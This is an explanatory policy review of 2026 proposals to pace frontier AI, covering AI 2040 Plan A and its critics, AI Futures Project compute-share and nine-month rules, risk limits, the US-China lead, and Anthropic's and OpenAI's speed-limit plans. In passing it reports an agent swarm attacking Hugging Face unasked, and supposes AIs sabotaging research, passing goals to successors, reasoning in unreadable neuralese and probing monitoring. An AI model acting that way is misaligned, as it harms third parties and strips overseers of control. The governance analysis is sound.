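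For this to work, each country would have to detect a breach within days or hours, and Davidson doubts that it could. By the time the rival noticed, a defector might have finished, or might have copied its models and methods to a safe place. It could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse that kind of work.

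The rival would then have to act quickly, because a defector could secretly disable the mechanism that stops its chips when the messages end, and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson proposes keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres. That helps with two countries but not with three. If Europe caught up and placed some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute alone and would have to rely on China to destroy some of it.

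Davidson worries most about whether a government would be willing to carry out the destruction. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attacks, but in Plan A it would discourage a government from enforcing the deal. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could join the race and keep them. Destruction would also have to cover the chip factories and robots, since a defector could otherwise rebuild quickly, and by the 2030s these would make up most of both economies. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the economy.

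AI 2040 partly answers this with its argument about seizure. A government that expects the rival to seize its data centres has a reason to destroy them even if it doesn't care about punishing the breach, because destroying them is better than losing them. But that argument applies to an open breakdown, when both sides know the deal is over, and is less convincing in the case Davidson fears, where one side has ambiguous evidence of secret cheating and the other denies it. The encrypted messages might help there, since withholding them would stop the rival's chips without destroying anything, and the two sides could restart the chips if the suspicion proved false.

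Davidson's remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy most of two economies before anyone could talk.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia, which would host data centres, as convenient locations rather than sovereign states with their own interests. Both would bargain over security guarantees and a share of the income, as would Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which also have leverage. Friedman also doubts that deliberately making infrastructure vulnerable produces stability.

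According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen, a co-author of the plan, thinks building more data centres during a deal makes sense only if growing quickly brings large benefits and both inspection and the destruction of the extra compute are reliable. Larsen and his co-authors therefore largely agree with Davidson about what would make the overhang dangerous, but disagree with him about how likely the safeguards are to work. They also believe that a world war after a failed Plan A would be no worse than an AI-driven war without the plan. Davidson's arithmetic suggests it would be worse unless most of the extra compute is destroyed first.

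### Growth through hardware or through software

Davidson's alternative reverses the plan by having governments ban new data centres and chip factories, then let capabilities rise slowly through better algorithms. With no extra chips to release, a collapse of the agreement would lead to a much slower intelligence explosion, and the parties could pause more safely.

The drawback would be less transparent AI. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text, which people can check for signs of trouble. If compute were scarce, developers would be drawn towards more efficient models that reason in neuralese, internal codes that people cannot read. Davidson considers this a serious disadvantage, though he expects that someone will have to learn to make such systems safe eventually. Under Plan A, capable but readable AIs would help with that work.

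The second disadvantage is theft. A covert project can copy an algorithm far more easily than it can hide a large data centre. Davidson would reduce the risk by improving security and favouring algorithms that work only at a very large scale or run badly on anyone else's chips.

Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, and believes the authors are too. His case for starting with software is that it is easier to reverse. If governments freeze hardware and later find they cannot trust models with unreadable reasoning, they can build more data centres, although this takes time. If they start with hardware and later find inspection is unreliable, they would have to destroy chips and factories that many people depend on. Iran could give up its centrifuges and uranium but not what it had learned by using them. Software knowledge is also hard to take back, so Davidson's approach is only partly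 easier to reverse.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favoured a similar variant, Plan A*, which would tightly restrict the supply of compute but let algorithms keep advancing. The commenter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases and considered it one of about five plans competitive with the scenario's own.

Others object that Plan A restricts software too little. One commenter argued that progress depends on researchers sharing ideas freely, so making every algorithm public could help someone find a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. A member of the scenario's team answered that the plan does try hard to slow algorithmic progress, and that limiting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

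### China's growing share

Davidson's other large worry is that the deal strengthens China. He estimates that before the deal the United States has 80 percent of the world's AI compute, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent. In 2040 the shares would be 35, 20 and 45 percent. The American advantage over China would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one, and China would also catch up in algorithms, because all of them would be public. If the deal then failed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would be in a much better position to win the race, and Davidson fears that this could end in a single global dictatorship. He does not think the objection is decisive, because he expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

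China's gain may also make a deal possible. A country that is behind has little reason to sign a common rate cap that preserves the gap. In the scenario, China signs because it is losing the race and a tie would be an improvement. But the same terms make the deal harder for the United States to accept. Mowshowitz reports two critics' view that China would refuse any deal that kept it behind and the United States would insist on staying ahead. He agrees that terms acceptable to both will be hard to find, but adds that many past agreements looked impossible until governments signed them.

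The bargaining model from the first section gives a rough check on whether this shift is slow enough to keep the peace. If China's chance of winning a race equals its share of the two countries' combined compute, that chance would rise from about 9 percent before the deal to about 36 percent in 2040, or 2.7 points a year on average. With the values used earlier, including a conflict that destroys a tenth of what the sides are fighting over, the largest first-year rise that peace could survive is about 12 points if the United States gets the most generous terms, but only about 1 point if China makes every offer. So even a shift spread over ten years could be too fast.

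Reliable destruction would change this result in two ways. First, if the extra chips were destroyed whenever the deal failed, the fallback balance would stay near ten to one however many data centres China had built, and power in the model's sense would hardly shift. Public algorithms would still help China after a collapse, but the main shift would come from compute. Second, failure would destroy much more of the total. If it destroyed half instead of a tenth, the tolerable first step would rise from 1 point to about 6, even if China made every offer. So if Davidson is right that neither government would carry out the destruction, the plan loses its protection against a fast race and much of what would make the deal stable for the United States.

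The growth of the wider economy raises a similar problem. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy 100 percent, so after ten years the United States has grown about nine times as much as China. Plan A would confine such AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

### How the parties would settle disputes

Under Plan A the parties would have to renegotiate constantly, because new methods would keep appearing and someone would have to decide which ones to allow. The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes this part of the plan most directly. It argues that the plan has detailed arrangements for monitoring and destroying chips, but almost nothing about how governments would decide what companies may do with the chips.

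In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let a model acquire new skills while in use. This could be very valuable, but it would undermine safety checks that rely on testing a model before its release. Chinese regulators think the technique is fine, but American ones want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. In general, the world bans practices that most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

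The critic objects that an agreement should narrow what the parties can fight over. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for example, exists so that power does not decide every case. Governments would hesitate to sign a deal in which the only step beyond verbal protest is to destroy much of each other's economy. The critic also doubts that the plan lacks such a procedure by oversight. With two main parties, any tiebreaker that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa.

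A co-author of the scenario replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and preferred to keep the plan loose. The co-author invited critics to propose something better, but argued that research transparency and the power to destroy each other's data centres would still improve on the present situation, with governments settling the rest case by case. The critic answered that this looseness would keep governments from signing. Leaders would exchange a vague risk from AI for a definite one, since their rival could use that power for reasons unrelated to AI. China might destroy American data centres if its economy depended less on AI chips than the American one did. It might also fear that an unstable American president would destroy Chinese ones.

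Bargaining theory supports the author's reply up to a point. In Powell's model nobody follows a procedure, yet an acceptable offer exists if a breakdown would be very harmful and power shifts slowly. But the model assumes that both sides know how harmful a breakdown would be and can see when one has begun. The critic usefully compares AI with nuclear weapons, where radar shows whether missiles are in the air. After a dangerous step in AI research, governments might have only a divided expert panel's judgment that it had probably happened. A government could then easily misjudge how far its rival will go.

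The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran handled deadlock by having UN sanctions return by default if nobody agreed. Plan A could have a milder default, under which a disputed method stayed off limits for a set period while the governments talked. This would favour whichever side wanted to go more slowly, and a government could abuse it to hold up a rival's best ideas. But it would give both sides a way to respond to a suspicious result without destroying data centres.

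## Limiting the share of compute spent on new capabilities

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, cannot begin until the American and Chinese governments reach a deal. In August 2026 the group's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed steps the United States could take alone. The paper followed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals in about a week and calls them tentative.

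Plan A limits how fast the world may add computing power. The August proposals mostly don't limit that growth, and instead restrict how American companies use the compute they have. The group suggests starting with a temporary pause, then either setting minimum shares of compute for certain uses or requiring AI research to rely on older models, and eventually moving to a limit on risk.

During the pause, companies would have to use all their compute for external inference, which means running finished models for outside customers. Any compute they couldn't use this way would sit idle. The group regards this as a stopgap, partly because engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

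### Minimum shares for customers and for safety research

Once training resumed, each leading company would have to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on external inference and at least 25 percent on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. In a July interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), Kokotajlo gave a simpler version, with 80 percent for customers and 20 percent for research and development.

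A company could get around the inference minimum by having a customer generate training data and then buying the data, or by training on records of what customers do with its models. The group would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check the accounts.

Because companies must publish their safety research, auditors don't have to decide whether each project is really safety work. That would be hard to judge, since most research improves both safety and capability, and a company knows far more about its own work than a regulator does. Under this rule, a company that spent its safety compute on capability work would be using its own compute to get results that every competitor could also use. However, companies might keep their best models and methods out of the safety experiments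 to avoid revealing them. The group would start by requiring companies to spend at least about 5 percent of their compute on safety, allow exceptions to publication for code that reveals a model's architecture, and raise the minimum to 25 percent once the arrangement seemed to work.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, finds a safety minimum appealing but sees obvious problems in defining what counts toward it. Requiring companies to publish their results avoids some of these problems, but if only one country requires it, Chinese companies could read the results too.

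The government would measure the capability of each company's models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimums in response. The group sets no target pace and gives no formula for the adjustment. Further adjustment could also do little if progress were still too fast under the full split. The group assumes that safety research would produce capability gains worth another 5 percent of compute, so moving the last 5 percent spent on new capabilities to customers would only halve the compute contributing to progress.

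### What a constant share slows

The group tested the split in its AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. The limits began at Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Progress slowed in the model, but most of the extra time came at relatively low capability levels. The group admits that it wants the opposite. It considers haste most dangerous late in the process, and expects delay to be worth more then because more capable AIs could use the time to work on alignment and governance.

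For example, suppose a limit slows research threefold at every stage. An early stage that would have taken a year now takes three years, a gain of two years. A later stage that would have taken a month now takes three months, a gain of only two months.

A constant share also works like a one-time cut, because after the initial drop the compute spent on new capabilities would grow as fast as the companies' total compute. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that by late 2026 training will take about 62 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute. Under the split, that share would fall to 5 percent, or to 10 percent with the gains from safety research included. If the companies' total compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide sales of AI chips have, within two to three years the smaller share would amount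 to as much compute as the original 62 percent did. A limit meant to keep each year's shift in power small would have to tighten as research sped up.

Extra time at low capability levels still has some value. The group notes that if American companies cannot protect their models from theft, staying longer at a lower level gives competitors less to steal.

### Research with models at least nine months old

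The alternative to minimum shares is to allow only AI models trained at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research. The government could instead set a capability threshold for research models, but the group considers that more complicated.

The rule automatically becomes stricter when progress speeds up. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a model nine months behind the frontier trails it by about 10 points. If progress were four times as fast, the same model would trail by about 42 points, which is close to the whole rise from GPT-4's score of 126 to the November record of 174. The rule would also make each round of recursive self-improvement take at least nine months, because a new model could not help build its successor before then. That would allow at most four rounds in three years, although human researchers with older models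 would keep making progress in between.

In the group's model, this rule allows faster progress than the minimum shares at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. As further benefits, the group expects that AIs able to sabotage research, or to make the next model loyal to themselves, would enter the research process later. It also expects that the public would usually get a new model before its developer could use it for research, the reverse of the normal order. People who doubt that AI research will speed up sharply have less reason to object, because they would expect the rule to change little.

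One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post argued that the rule would let capabilities build up without real-world feedback on alignment, and that it would be hard to say when a model's training ends. The point about feedback is only partly right, because companies could still sell new models and learn from how they behave. But developers keep training finished models, so a company could argue that its latest update to an old model does not restart the clock. A regulator would have to decide how much further training makes a model new.

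If only American companies had to follow the rule, a Chinese company with access to the newest American model could use it for research up to nine months before the model's developer could. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a grey market that already resells access to Anthropic's Claude in China.

### A limit of about 1 percent a month

Ideally, the group would limit risk directly, if a government could do this well. Independent assessors working inside the companies would estimate the chance that each company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would combine their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and keep each company's estimated risk below a maximum, for example 1 percent a month.

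That figure comes from an illustration. Suppose that going from Automated Coder to AIs that beat the top human experts at virtually all mental work would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of takeover. Suppose also that the rules could cut that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China, and that three companies are at the frontier.

The 1 percent limit fits these assumptions only if the period still lasts about 18 months. A limit that worked by slowing companies down would lengthen the period, so the risk would add up over more months. The table shows the total risk for three companies with the same constant, independent monthly risk.

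| Length of the period | Risk per company per month | Total chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 2.5% | 75% |
| 18 months | 1% | 42% |
| 30 months | 1% | 60% |
| 30 months | 0.6% | 42% |

If the rules added a year, the monthly limit would have to fall to about 0.6 percent to keep the total the same. The group expects less risk early on and would set a higher maximum for the worst months.

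Even the lower totals are very high. The group notes that US aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and it doubts that companies could easily get the risk down even to 1 percent a month.

A limit on risk would encourage precautions that a limit on compute would not. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor would have a reason to withdraw that model, and companies might agree to use safer algorithms even if they were ten times less efficient. They could also go faster when they had strong evidence of safety. Mowshowitz is most interested in limiting risk, although he considers it harder to implement.

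A risk limit, however, depends on risk estimates that nobody yet knows how to produce reliably. The group notes that a published risk report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contains no quantitative estimates. Companies would press assessors for lower figures, and a government could use inflated ones to punish a company it disliked. Cheating on a compute limit is easier to prove than cheating on a risk limit. A foreign rival would also find a risk limit harder to plan around, because the permitted pace would depend on the assessors' judgment.

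### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The AI Futures Project puts the current lead at about four to eight months. ChinaTalk's analysis puts it at six to seven months by release date, and its author would add about two more because American companies often hold their best models back for months.

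These figures measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the trailing country would need to reach today's frontier, which is a forecast and more uncertain. The case for one country slowing down alone depends on that forecast. The AI Futures Project thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

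ChinaTalk reaches a similar figure using estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation, though the evidence for this is scarce. ChinaTalk therefore concludes that the United States would lose a sizable part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited compute or automated research.

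The tighter the limits, the more of its lead the United States would lose. If training fell from 62 percent of American companies' compute to the equivalent of 10 percent, and Chinese companies kept their present share, the American advantage would drop from 16 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1. On the Institute's scaling, that is a lead of four to five months before accounting for distillation. If safety research added nothing to capabilities, the lead would be about one month. These figures are rough, and the lead would shrink gradually as each side trained new models, but they suggest that the United States could not keep the 70/25/5 split for long without an agreement.

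Tighter export controls could give it more room. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute through remote access to foreign data centres and another fifth from smuggled chips. The rule in force since November restricts the remote access. A person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot told Reuters that losing all overseas compute could increase the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could widen to nine months.

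### Slowing down alone

The AI Futures Project argues that domestic limits would be worthwhile even if China did not respond. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and steal, and the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. Racing might not secure the lead, because American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined government. Slowing down while improving security could give the United States a larger lead at the most dangerous capability levels. The group also hopes China would adopt similar limits for its own safety. Kokotajlo now favours regulating at home first and then inviting China to match.

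Opponents argue that the US lead is too small to give up. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would lose the competitive edge to China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). In bargaining terms, they object that a one-sided limit gives up power for nothing in return.

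The possibility of speeding up again partly answers this. Companies would still have the chips, and they could raise their compute for new capabilities about twelvefold by moving chips from serving customers back to training. That makes the threat to resume credible and gives China a reason to negotiate, but it also means China would face a sudden power shift if the limit ended. It is also unclear whether China would take a one-sided limit as an invitation to negotiate. Qi's article, in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see American calls for a slowdown as another way to contain China.

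Many in Washington want to widen the lead over China before slowing down. Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer. She argues that the demand for a bigger lead first could become a permanent argument against regulation, because fear of China's strengths in other areas, such as electricity and talent, sustains it whatever the tests show.

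### When to start, and under what law

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should start at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which its members' median estimates place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about how much good strict limits would do today, but all want to try moderate ones now, such as a minimum of 5 to 20 percent of compute for safety. The Institute for Progress proposes that the government set risk thresholds for automated AI research. Companies that crossed one would face incentives to move compute and staff to uses such as inference and new applications.

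The group believes that the US government could already require companies to slow down. One commenter replied that no existing statute mentions compute shares or capability caps, and that courts would probably reject an attempt to stretch emergency powers that far. Congress would have to pass a new law, and an agency would then need one to two years to write the rule. The commenter estimated that the whole process would take four to six years. On that estimate, a process begun in August 2026 would produce an enforceable rule between 2030 and 2032, around or after the latest of the group's median dates.

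Another commenter answered that Congress had passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic. BIS also moved quickly with the diffusion rule, but it could use its existing powers over exports, and no agency has similar powers over domestic training. Companies could accept limits voluntarily in the meantime, but a further commenter pointed out that they could then narrow the auditors' access once an audit threatened to delay training.

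## Speed limits proposed by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In August, the AI Futures Project proposed measures for the US government to impose on AI companies. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI published their own plans. Anthropic wants a law that would make developers wait before using a much stronger model to build its successors. OpenAI wants developers to agree on how far AI may surpass people, and to raise that limit as safety improves.

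### The July letter and the September essay

In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked for the tools to slow AI development rather than for a slowdown itself. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that there is no technical or governance means of slowing all the leading developers together. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like AI companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, even before the government gets involved.

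On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the slowdown itself was now necessary. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. His other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

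Amodei thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He now expects that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

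Two months later it was still unclear what this would involve. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguished pacing from a pause. Under pacing, governments would choose a speed, going faster when they were comfortable with security and slower when they were not. But he complained that no one knew how to implement it, and warned that policymakers would turn to a flawed version if nobody worked out a better one first.

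### A waiting period before a model helps build its successors

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines five principles for a US law. Three concern oversight: risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fifth concerns the pace of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

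Under the fourth principle, companies could not use a model much more capable than earlier ones to help develop the next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. They could still use it for safety work during the wait, which a qualified agency could extend. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait would give human researchers time to study a new model's properties.

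Anthropic is trying out a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the period over time.

A 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year, each built with the help of the one before, and a 90-day wait allows at most four. These maximums leave out the time needed for the research and training that follow the wait. If those took another 90 days, there would be about 2.4 generations a year with a 60-day wait, two with a 90-day wait and four with no wait.

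The limit applies to the chain, so a company could still finish a new model every month, as long as each came from research with models whose waiting period had ended. The next table shows how far those models would trail the newest one on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, first at the recent pace of about 14 points a year and then at four times that pace. The last row gives the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for comparison.

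| Wait | Longest chain in a year | Lag at 14 points a year | Lag at 56 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 generations | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| 60 days | 6 generations | 2.3 points | 9 points |
| 90 days | 4 generations | 3.5 points | 14 points |
| Nine months | 1.3 generations | 10 points | 42 points |

At the recent pace, a company would lose little by using a model two or three points behind its best. The waiting period would matter more if progress accelerated, and there is some evidence that it has. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, says METR found that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled within a year, mostly because the company used its own AI, although Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

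The waiting period does not limit how much better each generation may be. If every generation gained 12 points, four in a year would add 48 points, more than three times the recent pace. A wait of 60 to 90 days sets a minimum time between jumps, but a single jump could still be too large for any deal to survive in Powell's model. The wait gives a rival some warning only if the rival knows the new model exists and what it can do.

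Another difficulty is that the wait would apply only to much more capable models, so a company could make a series of small improvements and never have to wait. A regulator could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that had gone through a full waiting period.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed at least six weeks to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Mynavi News reports that smaller research projects continued. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow. They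 have found and fixed over 18,000 security problems, according to Diario TI.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check any of this, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research during the 14-day wait. The delay was older news than the headlines suggested, since Anthropic had mentioned postponing a new model "for more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing. The filing is some evidence that the delay is real because, as Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It does not show how long the delay would have been without the safety work.

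According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Some of Anthropic's rivals did not slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### Limiting compute or barring models above a threshold

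Under Amodei's fifth principle, lawmakers could limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, much as the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would. Alternatively, they could bar companies from training or deploying models above a certain level of capability until their safeguards had improved to match. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei prefers the second option. He proposes no specific thresholds and would let an agency set them.

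This preference is reasonable because a threshold applies to the finished model, so it also covers gains from better methods, and regulators would not have to sort capability work from safety work. But a law that blocks the *training* of a model relies on a forecast of what the model will be able to do, and developers sometimes get these forecasts wrong.

A capability threshold limits the level that companies may reach but not how quickly they get there. If the first threshold were 180 on Epoch's index, six points above the November record, the leading company would reach it in about five months at the recent pace, and in less than six weeks at four times that pace. The company would then have to stay at that level until its safeguards were adequate, but it could go on buying chips. If its computing power kept pace with worldwide chip sales, after a year's wait it would resume training with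 two and a half times as much. Its next jump in capability could therefore be larger than the one the threshold had stopped.

Lawmakers could combine the two rules into something close to a rate cap, though neither company has proposed this. If thresholds were five points apart and each model could cross at most one more than its predecessor, a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit progress to 20 to 30 points a year. That is faster than the recent pace, so the cap would limit sudden acceleration without slowing current progress. To hold progress to 14 points a year, the thresholds would have to be only two to four points apart, and an agency might struggle to measure such small differences reliably.

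### OpenAI's limit relative to people

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a shorter statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if its developers have aligned it perfectly. They therefore want "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

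Altman and Brockman also want developers to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The main test at the first threshold would be monitorability, or whether people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the plan a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot". He expects monitorability and alignment to hold back progress for now, and society to decide later how much smarter than people AI should become.

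The plan builds on a proposal that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on 22 November. He expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and fears that monitoring will not keep up. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he wants developers to stop at a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the tools that check a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning.

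Neither text fully specifies how the limits would work. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists three missing details: where the first limit would be, who would check that developers complied, and what would happen to those that did not.

### Why perplexity figures are hard to compare

OpenAI wants to track capability mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimate a probability for every possible next token. If a model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, its loss is the average of −ln p, and

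perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one fifth would have a loss of 1.61 and a perplexity of 5. Lower figures mean better predictions.

Laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, and Pachocki acknowledges that this makes their figures hard to compare, UA.News reports. One likely reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a whole passage the same probability, e^−2000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the first has an average loss per token of 2.0 and a perplexity of 7.4, while the second has a loss of 1.6 and a perplexity of 5.0. The second looks better, although both predict the passage equally well. Laboratories could remove this difference by averaging the loss over characters instead of tokens.

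The laboratories would find it harder to agree on a test text. Some kinds of text are much more predictable than others, so a model with a perplexity of 5 on one collection could have a very different perplexity on another. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, according to Diario TI, and outsiders cannot verify them. If the laboratories used a public text, a developer could train on it, deliberately or by accident, and get a better figure without having a better model.

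Perplexity also leaves out part of what makes current models capable. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He points out that loss describes a model after pretraining and does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve science problems and write code. A developer that had reached a perplexity limit could put its extra compute into that stage. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but he thinks any complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

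Perplexity is better than training compute in one respect, because it falls when pretraining methods improve as well as when developers use more chips. However, no perplexity score obviously corresponds to human ability, so perplexity alone cannot show how far a model surpasses people. OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure of capability.

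### Washington, antitrust and regulatory capture

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month the White House agreed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, so the administration has been more willing to accept checks on the companies than limits on their speed.

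Amodei faces questions in Congress about Anthropic's lobbying. A draft bill promoted by Anthropic leaked in October. Diario TI says it would have overridden state laws, whereas Amodei now writes that a federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that one of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise the draft. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI said that the company was lobbying for minimal oversight despite what Amodei's essays proposed. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and about keeping companies liable for the harm they cause, but he has doubts about enforcement because he expects that companies could game the required risk reports if they wanted to.

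Rival companies mostly supported the September essay. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it, and Altman said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. But an agreement among them would raise a problem under antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors to limit output. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. In November he proposed a law binding every frontier company, which would remove the need for a pact between them.

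OpenAI's plan is more vulnerable to this objection because it relies on standards that developers share and gives governments no specific role. Kaplan describes a version of Pachocki's idea in which each laboratory adopts the common limits individually. That might be legally safer, but it would not solve the problem Altman and Brockman complain about. They write that when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, it put itself at a real competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

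Others accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks made the charge in 2025. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, repeated it after the November essay, according to Freedom Bunker. He argued that large companies can afford the lawyers that such rules require, and that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who could shut an AI company down.

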